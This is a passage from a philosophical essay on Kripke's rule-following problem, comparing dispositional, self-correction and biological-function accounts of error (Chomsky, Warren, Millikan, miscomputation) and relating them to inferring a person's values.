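Chomsky could answer that the fact is the state of the speaker's brain that a true theory of their language would describe. Whether this is enough depends on how the rival theories differ. If the usual grammar with a memory limit and the capped grammar without one predict different experimental results or different mechanisms in the brain, they differ over an ordinary matter of fact, and Chomsky's reply is adequate. But they may predict the same observations, inside the brain and out, and differ only over whether a reader who rejects the sentence about the nurse has failed to apply one rule or has correctly applied another. Then no evidence favours either theory,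 and calling one better doesn't explain what makes it true.

Chomsky's denial that competence is normative is easier to accept for grammar than for addition. An English speaker who overlooks a missing verb might have a stored grammar that excludes the sentence and a separate reading mechanism that accepts it. The error would then be a mismatch between two parts of the same person, and we could describe it without saying what the speaker ought to do. This explanation works only if the grammar is a separate part with its own effects, and the recurrent network is a reason to doubt that it has to be.

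In a 1989 paper on rule-following and theoretical linguistics, the philosopher Crispin Wright objected to Chomsky's reply. You normally know what you mean by "plus", or what you intend to do this afternoon, without having to infer it. If following a rule consists in being in some hidden state that scientists have to infer, it is hard to see how you could know directly which rule you are following. Chomsky can accept that people lack this direct knowledge of syntax, since they can't state most of its rules. It is harder to accept for the meaning of "plus", or for what the smoker wants, because the smoker's sincere statement that they want to quit would become one more piece of data for somebody else's theory.

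Wright also saw a difficulty for linguistics. Linguists want to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and they do so by attributing to speakers rules that already settle what those sentences mean. If people's considered judgments help to determine what counts as following the rules, the rules cannot fully explain those judgments.

### Relaxing the limit

We can test whether people follow the usual grammar or the capped grammar by helping them to remember. If readers know how to interpret the sentence about the nurse and only lack memory, they should do better when they can keep track of the clauses on paper, even without being taught any grammar. If their grammar is capped, paper should make no difference. Likewise, someone who forgets to carry when adding in their head should forget less often when writing the sum down, but someone who follows the no-carry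 rule will still write 115.

We have some reason to trust an idealisation that passes this kind of test. Native English speakers in a hurry may accept "The key to the cabinets were rusty", but they are more likely to reject it when they have time to think. Only the time available changes, and their judgments move towards the grammar that linguists attribute to them. Kripke objected that we have no idea what a person with a bigger brain would say about enormous numbers, but we can find out what people say when they have a few more seconds or a sheet of paper.

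The evidence for doubly embedded sentences is less impressive. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, reported that people in earlier studies had typically rejected such sentences as ungrammatical and often couldn't work out what they meant. Their further work in 1970 suggested that written aids and time to rehearse may improve performance somewhat. Teaching people the construction did not help much. In another early experiment, people interpreted sentences with several embedded clauses as ungrammatical attempts at a sentence with one, roughly as we would expect from the capped grammar.

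Perhaps paper only partly makes up for limited memory, or perhaps some people never acquired the full rule. *Real Language Users* quotes Chomsky's 1980 remark that many people may never develop some complex structures, possibly because their surroundings don't give them enough stimulation. Their difficulty would then lie in their competence, and a pencil would not remove it. We would have to test each person to find out which grammar they have, instead of attributing the ideal speaker's grammar to everyone.

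The test can mislead us if the aid supplies the knowledge we wanted to detect. A calculator would give someone who follows the no-carry rule the answer 125, but it wouldn't show that they had known how to add. Paper may also let a reader solve a sentence like a puzzle, by a method they don't normally use to understand English. The theorist must also be able to describe the limit without mentioning the rule. Limited memory meets this requirement because we can measure how many digits someone can repeat back. If we instead defined the limit as "whatever stops people from following the grammar", we could make any grammar fit people's behaviour.

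Even a clear success wouldn't completely answer the sceptic, because what people do with paper is another finite set of dispositions. The test can count against a grammar that allows at most one embedded clause, but not against one whose limit is so high that nobody could ever write down a sentence that exceeds it.

The test fails when we can't find a separate limit to relax. English readers who overlook the missing verb seem to lack the practice that German readers get, but giving them practice might change their knowledge of the language as well as their memory. Kripke's person who reliably answers 10 when asked for 6 plus 5 has even fewer limits we could relax. The numbers are small, the person is paying attention, and they will write 10 just as readily as they say it. The test therefore gives us no reason to attribute addition to them, although most of us would say that they are trying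 to add and getting it wrong. The test helps with errors that come from a shortage of time or memory, but not with many of the characteristic errors that Chomsky also wanted to set aside.

We can try the same test on the smoker. If more sleep, better information or a day to think it over stops them buying cigarettes, we have some reason to say that tiredness, ignorance or haste had kept them from acting on what they wanted. If they carry on, we can treat the craving as a limit only if we have already decided that it is no part of what the smoker values. Stopping the purchases with a drug that removes the craving wouldn't show that it is a limit. A drug that removed a person's love of music would also stop them going to concerts, but we wouldn't conclude that they had never really wanted to go. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's use of competence to defend human rationality likewise needs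 a way to identify interference with reasoning that doesn't assume what good reasoning is.

Chomsky's distinction has also been adopted by researchers who compare people with machines. The psychologist Chaz Firestone introduced it to that field in a 2020 paper, arguing that a machine may have an ability and still fail a test of it, so a fair comparison should place people and machines under similar constraints. Later researchers have looked for such constraints in language models, programs trained to predict text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe models that can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models reverse such facts easily when the prompt contains them, so the failure seems to come from how training stored the information and not from an inability to reverse a relation. Another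 failure is harder to attribute to a limit separate from the ability itself. GPT-4, released in 2023, decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks which kind of algorithm such models implement, and argues that they sometimes compute with internal representations instead of looking answers up. He adds that a system can have a good internal map and still fail reliably if it uses the map wrongly, like someone who holds a street map upside down.

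## Dispositional replies: ideal conditions, simple steps and self-correction

People who have paper, extra time and a chance to check their answers show dispositions that they don't show in a hurry. Several philosophers have argued that such dispositions are enough to answer Kripke. They accept that we can't infer what someone means from everything they are disposed to say, because people are disposed to make mistakes. But perhaps only some of those dispositions determine which rule the person is following. If we can pick them out without mentioning the rule, we can count any answer that conflicts with them as a mistake.

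### Ideal conditions

One way to pick out the dispositions that determine what you mean is to ask what you would say if nothing interfered and you had all the memory and time you needed. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because every disposition depends on the absence of interference. Sugar is soluble even when a sealed jar keeps it from dissolving. Kripke complained that nobody knows what a person with a bigger brain would say, but Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, replied that we don't need to know everything about the ideal case. Physicists can't say all that would be true if molecules met the assumptions of the ideal gas laws, but they know that the volume of such a gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it. Similarly, we may know that a person who survived a journey to Alpha Centauri would call the horses there "horses", without knowing what else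 the journey would do to them.

But some idealizations reveal nothing about the thing we started with. If a tortoise were much bigger and faster, it would overtake a hare, but it doesn't follow that tortoises can overtake hares. Boghossian admitted that nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations are legitimate, though he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the ones needed for addition are not.

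*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) offers a useful test of whether a disposition really belongs to a thing. ("Kripkenstein" is philosophers' nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke read him.) An ordinary glass would break if you struck it, because of the structure it has now. A diamond cup would also break if you first gave it the structure of glass, but that is no fact about the cup as it is. Similarly, what a person would answer if given extra brain matter is no fact about the person as they are. A person given a very long life and an endless supply of paper and pencils still uses the brain they have, so Guardo allows that these dispositions are really theirs. But paper and pencils wouldn't correct someone who makes the same mistake every time. We could look for other conditions in which the person uses their own brain and always gives the sum, but we would need a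 reason to prefer those conditions to the ones with paper and pencils. The only obvious reason is that they lead to addition, which assumes that the person means addition.

Boghossian's own objection also concerns mistakes. Someone who calls horses "horse" will also call a cow "horse" on a dark night if the cow looks enough like a horse. If all their dispositions count, the word means "horse or cow" for them, and they were right about the cow. Counting only what they say in good light doesn't solve the problem, because what people say about what they see also depends on their other beliefs. In perfect daylight, someone may take a currawong (another black-and-white Australian bird) for a magpie because they think magpies look like that, or because they think only magpies live nearby. They may believe either of these things because the Pope told them so and they believe whatever he says.

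An unlimited number of sets of beliefs could produce this mistake, and ideal conditions would have to exclude them all. To specify such conditions, we would have to say in physical terms which brain states are beliefs about magpies. But if we could already do that, we wouldn't need dispositions to explain what makes a brain state a belief about magpies.

The same trouble arises for addition. A rested person with plenty of paper may say 115 because they trust a misprinted table, or because a teacher once told them never to carry. Excluding "misleading beliefs about carrying" does not help, because a belief about carrying is misleading only if the right answer is 125.

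Boghossian had a further reason to doubt that such conditions exist. The shape of an object doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so we shouldn't expect to find circumstances that guarantee correct judgments about shape, even if there may be circumstances in which nobody could be wrong about whether they are in pain. A theory that requires such circumstances for every word is therefore probably wrong about words for shapes.

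Both of Boghossian's arguments target conditions that rule out every mistake, so they are weaker against a theory that only requires mistakes to be rare.

### Adding in small steps

Jared Warren proposed a theory of that kind in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). As Guardo explains it, you have a simple disposition to answer 5 when asked for 2 plus 3. You have a complex disposition to answer 3,997 when asked for 1,091 plus 2,906, because you reach it through a series of steps. You have neither kind of disposition for numbers so long that you would die before finishing. But for each column, you are still disposed to add its two digits and any carried 1, write down a digit and move left. Warren calls these linked dispositions together a composite disposition to give the sum.

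Every step in such a sum can be familiar. A column contains two digits, each from 0 to 9, with or without a carried 1, which makes 200 possible cases. Someone who can handle those 200 cases can handle any column of any sum. This answer to the problem of huge numbers doesn't require us to imagine a bigger brain, and Guardo finds it promising. It still involves some idealization, because the person never joins up all the steps of a very long sum, and the theorist has to do it for them.

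To deal with mistakes, Warren adds three requirements. The disposition must be general, meaning that the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. It must be stable, so that repeated checking tends to produce the same answer. And conditions must be normal, meaning that nothing inside or outside the person interferes with how their mind works.

Suppose a person gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and slips at different steps are independent. The probability that they complete a 1,000-step addition without a slip is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Their final answer will be wrong nearly two times in three, unless some slips cancel out. They will complete a 10,000-step addition without a slip about once in 22,000 attempts. If we looked only at final answers, we could hardly say that this person was disposed to give the sum.

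But at every step, they give the right answer 999 times out of 1,000. If we take the most frequent answer at each step and link the steps, we get addition, for numbers of any length. We can also identify slips without mentioning addition, as steps where the person didn't do what they nearly always do there. Warren's imaginary speaker, Ludwig, forgets to carry the 1 at the 17th step of a sum. Warren counts this as a mistake because Ludwig has a general and stable disposition to carry the 1 at that step in normal situations.

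Checking also helps. If the person does each step three times and keeps any answer that comes up at least twice, they will go wrong on at most about three steps in a million, and so get the whole 1,000-step sum right at least 99.7% of the time.

Someone might always drop the carry, even when they are rested, paying attention and checking their work. Their disposition is general and stable, and the conditions are normal. Linking their most frequent answers at each step gives the no-carry rule. On Warren's account, this person means the no-carry function by "plus", and 115 is correct. If they carried once in a thousand sums and answered 125, that answer would count as a slip.

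Warren could accept this result. If someone never carries and no amount of checking makes them uneasy, perhaps they do mean something else by "plus". A similar case in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg 2025) makes this harder to accept. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches calls both "elms", but knows that they are two kinds of tree and that "elm" is the name of only one. On Warren's account, the word means "elm or beech" for them, although they would deny it. The person who drops the carry might likewise insist that 68 plus 57 is whatever number you get by counting both heaps together. Warren's account gives more weight to their column sums than to that belief, and it isn't clear why it should.

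Berg also doubts that the condition of stability can distinguish addition from its rivals. Suppose we number a person's attempts at a sum, and consider a rule that requires the quus value on prime-numbered attempts and the sum on all others. Someone who always gives the sum breaks this rule on the prime-numbered attempts. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger, falling from 25% of the first 100 numbers to under 8% of the first million. The proportion of attempts on which the person breaks the rule therefore shrinks towards zero, which is all that stability, as Berg defines it, requires.

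A fair reply is that on the seventh attempt, as on every other, the person is far more likely to say 125 than 5. We can therefore reject the strange rule by comparing it with their most likely answer on each attempt instead of with their answers overall. But how likely an answer is depends on how we describe the attempt. If we describe it as "the seventh attempt, by a rested person", the likely answer is 125. If we also mention that a particular neuron is about to misfire, the likely answer may be 115. To count the misfire as a slip, we have to leave it out of the description for some reason other than that it leads to the wrong answer.

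Berg raises a similar worry about which situations to group together. Someone who talks about money every day and rivers once a year almost always uses "bank" for financial institutions. If we group all their uses of the word together, we have to say that they never mean a river bank. We can avoid this by separating the two kinds of use, but then a sceptic can ask why a person who once said that 2 plus 2 is 9 wasn't using "plus" in a second sense on that occasion.

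Warren concedes that some errors may survive even in normal situations, because his conditions may fail to exclude some source of interference. Berg takes this to be fatal. If the person's dispositions in normal situations determine what they mean, it is hard to see what standard an error in those situations would violate. I think this is a problem only for regular errors. An occasional slip in a normal situation still conflicts with what the person nearly always does, so Warren can call it an error. He can't give a similar explanation for an error that someone makes every time.

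### Why these dispositions?

Even if the dispositions they pick out matched addition perfectly, dispositionalists would still face what Guardo calls the Privilege Argument. You are disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" when you are sober, and you may be disposed to answer 5 if someone asks you while you are on LSD. You have both dispositions now, so dispositionalists must explain why what you mean depends on the sober one.

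Replying that the sober answer is the right one would be circular, because 125 is right only if "plus" means addition, and we were trying to explain what makes it mean addition. The sensible results of Warren's theory aren't enough to establish it either. In Guardo's view, Warren has shown at most that if meaning consists in these dispositions, we aren't hopelessly wrong about what our words mean. Guardo compares Warren's theory with the claim that the brain stores general knowledge, such as the fact that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex. Neuroscientists support this claim with evidence from patients with brain damage and from brain scans that the neocortex is special, and they have at least a rough idea of how the storage might work.

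A reviewer suggested to Guardo that Warren could split the explanation into two stages. Physicists first explain heat as the motion of molecules, and can then add facts about skin and what people want to explain why you shouldn't put your hand in boiling water. Warren could likewise use dispositions to explain what "plus" refers to, and then add that you care about getting sums right to explain why you should say 125. Guardo answers that the cases differ, because a word's referring to something already consists in some uses of it being correct and others not. Warren would therefore have to explain correctness in the first stage.

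Warren can discount LSD because he judges whether a situation is normal by the circumstances in which the speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Our ancestors' brains worked in air with plenty of oxygen, so oxygen doesn't interfere with our thinking, whereas a drug may. This borrows a standard of normality from biology, which may or may not be able to provide one. Even if it can, the standard won't help with the person who drops the carry, since they may do so in normal conditions.

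The same choice determines what Warren's conditions would imply about the smoker. If a morning with a craving counts as normal, the smoker values smoking, and the occasional morning when they walk past the shop without buying cigarettes is a slip. If the craving counts as interference, we may conclude that the smoker doesn't value smoking and that buying cigarettes is the slip.

Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, points out that the sceptic can question sums you have already done. This matters because the familiar version of Kripke's argument uses sums you have never done, and the 200 cases of column addition seem to leave none. Consider a function, "grus", that used to equal addition but now always equals 5. However often you have answered 112 to 56 plus 56, your past answers fit grus as well as addition. Guardo argues that if your dispositions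 don't specify dates, your answers would have fitted both functions even if you had carried out every disposition in the past. If they do specify dates, Guardo thinks the dispositionalist is assuming what the sceptic disputes. That seems less obvious, because you were surely disposed last year to answer 112 if somebody asked you this year, and a dispositionalist can cite that without saying what you meant.

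The other objection, from Guardo's *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, resembles Wright's objection to Chomsky that you know what you mean without inferring it. You don't know in that way what you are disposed to say about every pair of enormous numbers, so meaning addition can't just be having those dispositions. Someone might reply that people knew there was water in a glass long before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen. This reply is available to those who think scientists could discover that meaning consists in dispositions. It is less useful to the philosophers Guardo has in mind, who claim that having dispositions is what we mean by "meaning".

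### Correcting yourself

People sometimes take back their answers, and Simon Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, and Philip Pettit (1990), in *The Reality of Rule-Following*, allowed for this in their accounts of rules. On a view built from their suggestions, an error is an answer you would retract if you checked it, or if you noticed that it conflicted with your other answers and tried to resolve the conflict.

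This handles the dropped carry much better. Suppose a pupil who never carries says that 68 plus 57 is 115. If we move two pebbles from a heap of 57 to a heap of 68, we get heaps of 55 and 70. The pupil correctly says that these add up to 125, because nothing carries out of the right-hand column. But moving pebbles between heaps can't change the total. If the pupil sees this and takes back 115, then 115 was an error by their own standards, even though they would have said it every time. Another pupil might say that "plus" has nothing to do with heaps, and that pupil has a better claim to be following the no-carry rule. So the two people we couldn't tell apart by setting more sums may still have different dispositions, which we can find by showing each of them the conflict between the two answers.

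Pettit's version also avoids listing ideal conditions in advance. If I disagree with what I said yesterday, or with what you say now, I assume that something went wrong in one of the two cases and look for the cause. I may find that I was tired, or that the light was bad, and discount my earlier answer. We learn which conditions are good by settling disagreements in this way.

But we need to know a lot about a person's mind before we can say that they are correcting themselves. The pupil has to take the column sum and the heaps as two answers to one question, and has to take back 115 because they think it is wrong, not because the teacher frowned. If we need to know what the pupil is thinking to say this, Boghossian's complaint applies again. Boghossian quotes Blackburn as conceding something close to it. Blackburn thought that dispositions must give us standards for selecting the function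 a person means, but that they couldn't tell us what it is to be faithful to a rule adopted earlier.

### Slips that the brain detects

Some corrections happen too fast for people to have thought about rules, and psychologists can measure these without asking people what they mean. When someone makes the wrong response in a quick task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage that peaks within about a tenth of a second. Michael Falkenstein's group and William Gehring's group each described this signal, now called the error-related negativity, in the early 1990s. In an experiment Gehring's group published in 1993, people saw rows of letters such as SSHSS and responded with one hand if the middle letter was H and with the other if it was S. The signal after an error was larger when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed. When the signal was larger, people were also more likely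 to correct the error and slower to respond on the next trial.

One common explanation is that the brain keeps processing the letters after the hand has started to move, and the signal arises when the response the brain now favours conflicts with the one already under way. This is close to what a defender of self-correction wants, because a conflict between two processes is a physical event that can be detected without choosing a program. But a weaker version of the signal often follows correct responses too, so researchers rely on the instructions they gave to decide which signals mark errors.

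The signal doesn't always lead people to retract anything, either. Sander Nieuwenhuis and his colleagues reported in 2001 on people who had been told to look away from a shape that suddenly appeared. They often glanced at it first without realising. The early signal was about as large after these unnoticed errors as after the ones they noticed, and only a later positive voltage clearly distinguished the two. (Some later experiments have found a smaller early signal when people don't notice the error.)

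In a 2010 paper, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated two kinds of error detection in skilled typists. In three experiments, typists typed single words while a program showed their typing on a screen. The program secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. Logan and Crump compared what the typists said about their accuracy with whether they slowed down after a mistake, as typists usually do.

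| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Did typing slow down? | What typists tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right keys | The right word | No | Correct |
| A wrong key | An error | Yes | Error |
| A wrong key | The right word | Yes | Correct |
| The right keys | An error | No | Error |

Typists took credit for the program's corrections and blame for the errors it inserted, but their fingers slowed only after errors they had made themselves. In one experiment, Logan and Crump told the typists that the program might change what they typed. The typists got better at recognising that the inserted errors weren't theirs, but still tended to take credit for the corrections.

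Suppose the screen shows a typo in a word that a typist typed correctly. The word counts as an error if an error is whatever the typist would retract on checking the screen, but not if it is whatever makes their fingers slow down. The two kinds of detection usually agree, because screens usually show what people type. When they disagree, somebody has to decide which one sets the standard. Typists would probably change their reports if they saw a recording of their keystrokes, but we chose the recording because we already knew it would show what they had really typed.

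Slowing down isn't a perfect sign of error. Wim Notebaert and his colleagues showed in 2009 that when a task is hard enough for errors to outnumber correct responses, people slow down after the correct ones. The slowing may be partly a reaction to surprise. A person who always drops the carry has nothing to be surprised by, and we have no reason to expect a conflict signal unless some other process in their brain is producing 125. These experiments are good evidence that brains register many of their own slips, but they are much less informative about regular errors.

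### Corrections in a different order

In the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Richard remarked that the result of correcting someone may depend on the order of the corrections, which also counts against this account of error. He imagined that Bob could meet his corrections in several ways. Each would lead him to a different moral conclusion, which he would then keep whatever arguments he heard. Richard thought there would be no fact about which conclusion was Bob's morality before anyone corrected him. He also guessed that such cases are common, in which case there may be no facts about what anybody's morality is.

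The same thing could happen to our pupil. If they see the two heaps first, they may give up 115, learn to carry, and trust their column sums from then on. But suppose they first watch several people miscount large heaps, and decide that nobody can count reliably beyond a hundred. When the pebbles later come to 125, they blame the counting and keep to 115. In both cases the pupil starts with the same dispositions, checks their answers and resolves the clash.

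With addition, this is possible but not a serious worry. The pupil can count in tens, take 57 away again, or use smaller heaps that anyone can count, and nearly all of these checks support carrying. To keep their old answer, the pupil would have to explain away most of the checks. We could also tell them that they would have reached a different answer if they had seen things in another order, and many people would take that as a reason to think again.

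Values may have fewer independent checks. A smoker who first spends a month with a friend dying of lung cancer may quit and come to regard talk of the pleasure of smoking as a product of addiction. If the same smoker first falls in with people who despise caution, they may come to regard health warnings as nagging. Each version of the smoker might hear the other's reasons and be unmoved. We could say that the smoker originally valued only what they would come to value in whatever order they encountered the reasons. This is consistent, but it may leave the most important question about the smoker unanswered.

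Richard's other worry was that nobody could be stubbornly wrong. If an error is something you would retract, then a person who no longer responds to argument makes no errors, and any contradictions in their beliefs become part of their true morality. Kripke's person who answers 10 to 6 plus 5 would be in the same position if they stood by that answer after every check. We might be willing to say that this person doesn't mean addition, but it is harder to say that a smoker has settled what they value just because they have stopped listening.

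## Biological function as the standard of error

When Warren counted oxygen as normal and LSD as interference, he relied on the conditions in which human minds evolved. Other philosophers give evolution a larger role. A heart that stops pumping has gone wrong even if nothing could ever restart it, because hearts are for pumping blood. If brains are for something in the same sense, an answer could be a mistake even if the brain always gave it and would never retract it.

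In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Ruth Millikan (1990) answered Kripke directly by appealing to biological function. She agreed with him that dispositions don't determine what a person means by "plus", and added that dispositions to correct yourself don't determine it either, since she often miscorrected herself when adding long columns of figures. In her view, to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it, and a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. A purpose that you state to yourself needs interpreting, like any other instruction, so our most basic purposes must be unstated. Millikan took these to be biological functions. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever earlier examples of the trait did that explains why the trait still exists. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise, because only the pumping helped animals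 survive and reproduce.

### The hoverfly's rule

Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whose work Millikan used, the male turns and accelerates along a straight line to intercept the female, rather than steering towards her. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so the correct turn depends only on where the female's image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. He turns by the angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, that gives 60 − 10 − 180, a turn of 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The male presumably does no arithmetic, but he turns by this rule whether he has spotted a female, another male, a dried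 pea or a flying block of wood.

Millikan then invented a hoverfly version of quus. Suppose that no female has ever passed a male so that her image moved across his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction. Under the "quoverfly rule", a male should turn by the usual formula except in that range, where he should do nothing. Every successful chase so far fits both rules. But Millikan asks why the males' ancestors caught females, and the exception plays no part in the explanation. In the same way, a red coat with a fur lining keeps you warm because of the fur, not the colour. So the male's function is to follow the plain formula, and if a female passes at 505 degrees per second and he stays put, he has made an error.

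Suppose that every healthy male has a blind spot for those speeds because of the way hoverflies are built. The quoverfly rule then fits the dispositions of every normal male that has ever lived. Millikan still denies that the males have the function of following it, because staying put never helped any of their ancestors to reproduce. Unlike the dispositional accounts, hers therefore allows for an error that all members of a species make every time, in good conditions, without any tendency to correct it. Her standard is also stricter than that of resource-rational accounts of bias, which judge a mind by the best it could do within its limits.

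A mechanism can fail most of the time and still have its function. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is a function of sperm because only those that did so left copies of themselves. Conversely, if a gust of wind happens to turn a male hoverfly in the right direction, he matches the rule without following it, since his own mechanism didn't produce the turn.

A further function of the male's chase is to catch females. Millikan calls the rule about the image on the male's retina "proximal" and the rule about females "distal", and treats following the first as a means of following the second. When the male darts after a distant bird, he follows the proximal rule perfectly but fails to follow the distal one.

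### Soap, bicycles and sums

Nobody thinks that our ancestors survived because they could add 68 and 57, so Millikan had to explain how an animal can acquire a function that none of its ancestors had. Her example is a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something and afterwards refuses anything that tastes the same. The inborn mechanism responsible has the function of making rats follow the general rule of avoiding any taste that came before an illness. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, the general rule implies a new rule for that rat, which is not to eat anything that tastes like soap. Following the new rule immediately becomes one of the rat's functions, even if no rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap before. Similarly, a circus poodle that rides a bicycle to get its dinner is using its learning mechanisms for their biological function, although its ancestors got their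 dinners in other ways.

People have more flexible ways of learning, and Millikan proposed that these, together with ordinary training in arithmetic, give us the function of adding when we see "plus". She left it to psychologists to say what the mechanisms are and how training produces this result, and described her solution as a rough outline.

Even an outline of the functional account can distinguish two people who give the same answers. Suppose one pupil never picked up carrying from a teacher who used it, while another deliberately learned a no-carry rule as a game. Both answer 115 when asked to add 68 and 57. If the mechanism by which people learn arithmetic has the function of picking up what the teacher is doing, the first pupil has the function of adding and fails at it, while the second makes no mistake.

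Suppose that an infection made the rat ill and the soap was harmless. Millikan says that the rat still acquires the function of avoiding soap, because its mechanism worked properly on misleading evidence. A pupil who had seen only sums in which nothing carries might learn the no-carry rule in much the same way. The answer 115 would then be correct by the rule the pupil derived from those examples, but an error by the distal standard of adding as the teacher does. Both standards would have a basis in the pupil's history, so we would have to choose one before calling 115 a mistake.

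### A purpose or only a cause?

Kripke claims that nothing physical determines which program a brain follows. Millikan can reply that the brain's evolutionary history determines it. Which ancestors reproduced, and how their organs helped them do so, are causal facts that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. She can still agree with Kripke that nothing in the brain's present structure makes one event a malfunction and another not, but his comparison of the brain to an object that fell from the sky ignores the brain's ancestry.

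Burgess argues for Kripke's side, though not in reply to Millikan. He starts from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines a function as an activity *or* a purpose. The Jarvik artificial heart has a purpose because its inventor designed it to circulate blood. But if natural selection produced the natural heart, nobody designed it or intended anything by it. Animals with an efficient way of moving fluids around their bodies tended to survive and reproduce better than others. Burgess concludes that Darwin's followers can say what the heart does, but not what it is for.

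This is partly a dispute about a word. Millikan uses "biological purpose" to mean an effect that explains why a trait spread, and traits certainly have such effects. Kripke's objection from error requires a standard that actual behaviour can fail to meet, and she provides one, since a fluttering heart isn't doing what kept hearts in existence. It is less clear that she provides an "ought". The fact that earlier hearts pumped explains why this heart exists, but it takes a further step to conclude that this heart *should* pump. That step matters only if, as Kripke thought, meaning addition by "plus" tells you what you should say.

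### Machines that miscompute

Philosophers of computing have a parallel debate about miscomputation, which is roughly when a system computes something other than what it is supposed to. Suppose a calculator shows 115 for 68 + 57. A worn part may have lost the carry, which is a hardware error. A programmer may have left the carry out, or the designer may have drawn a circuit that never carries and the factory built it as drawn.

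Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, counts mistakes by designers, programmers and users, as well as breakdowns, as sources of miscomputation. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also treat malfunction as only one type of miscomputation and distinguish errors of functioning from errors of design. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, recalls objecting in 2014 that a machine that correctly runs a bad program has done nothing wrong itself. On his earlier view, only the worn part could make the calculator miscompute. He now denies that even the worn part could do so. Suppose damage to a logic gate makes it respond when either input is on, rather than only when both are. Dewhurst says that the damage is a malfunction but that the gate is now correctly following the rule built into its new structure.

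This resembles the strict reading of implementation, which counts every lapse as part of the algorithm. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, accepts something similar for what a system *does* compute, which he thinks depends only on its present structure. But he thinks what it *should* compute depends on something outside the system, such as its evolutionary history or a designer's intentions. If an animal needs part of its brain to compute one function and a lesion makes it compute another, that part miscomputes. A machine with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing anything.

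*The Challenge of Miscomputation* (Fresco and Shagrir, 2026) raises a dilemma for theories that define computing by a norm. If the norm is to compute one particular function, a system that deviates from it isn't computing at all, and so can't be miscomputing. If the norm is only to compute some function, a system that computes the wrong one still complies. Tucker's theory seems to avoid both results, because under it a system can compute without any norm and needs one only to miscompute.

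However, Tucker leaves the source of the norm open and invites readers to choose whichever account of biological function they prefer. His theory therefore can't replace one like Millikan's. He also assumes, for simplicity, that a system always does what its structure disposes it to do, so he sets aside the case of someone who normally carries when adding but forgets once. When a reader asked Piccinini how miscomputation differs from Kripke's problem, he replied that Kripke was talking about people, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers, though he thought there was a connection worth exploring. Anyone who thinks that people follow rules by means of their brains will find it hard to separate the two problems.

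### Untested rules and accidental people

Millikan's answer to the quoverfly rule depends on treating the exception as an addition to a simpler rule. She acknowledges assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones constructed like quus, and says that defending this assumption is not her project. Without this assumption, someone could explain the ancestors' success by the quoverfly rule and object that the plain formula adds a needless instruction about speeds that never occurred. So when two rules always gave the same results in the past, we can't use selection history to choose between them unless we also have a reason to regard one as more natural. The same is true of addition and a rival that differs from it only for numbers no one has ever reached.

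A different objection concerns a creature with no history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of you, like the Swampman that Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. The duplicate would answer 125 to 68 plus 57, just as you would. But Millikan holds that function always derives from history, so the duplicate's brain would have no functions. The duplicate wouldn't mean addition, and it wouldn't be making a mistake if it said 115. It apparently couldn't acquire functions by learning either, since on Millikan's account learned functions come from inborn mechanisms that selection favoured.

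The duplicate is an object that fell from the sky, and here Millikan would have to agree with Kripke. This need not trouble her, because no such creature has ever existed. But the duplicate would miss your family and try to get home to them, and it is hard to believe that it wouldn't want to see them. The example also matters for value extraction, because scans of your brain and the duplicate's would be identical. If Millikan is right, an observer could not tell what you mean or want from a scan without also knowing where your brain came from.

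### A taste for sweetness

People usually want their hearts to do what hearts were selected to do, but they may not want what their desires were selected to achieve. It seems plausible that people like sweet food because ripe fruit gave their ancestors energy when food was scarce. If so, the taste has the distal function of getting energy. Someone who chooses a diet cola gets the sweetness without the energy, and so fails by that standard, as the hoverfly does when it chases a pebble. An observer who inferred the drinker's values from that function would hand over a cola with sugar, although the drinker chose the diet version to avoid it. If the observer traced the function back further, to leaving descendants, they might infer a goal that the drinker doesn't want at all.

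We could use the proximal standard and say that the taste is for sweet things. The diet cola is then a success, but so is a fifth slice of cake that the eater regrets. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero's *On malfunctioning software* distinguishes dysfunction, in which an artefact fails to do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, in which it may do that but also has unintended and undesirable effects. A taste for sweetness on a street full of cake shops looks like misfunction. But we can call its effects undesirable only if we already know what the person would rather have.

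Dewhurst describes a more serious case from the philosopher Justin Garson. A child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home may later be diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safe one. Garson suggests that in many such cases nothing has malfunctioned, and a system that works well is in the wrong environment. He may be right about the mechanism, but the child may grow up to hate their own temper, and the absence of a malfunction gives us no reason to count the aggression among their values.

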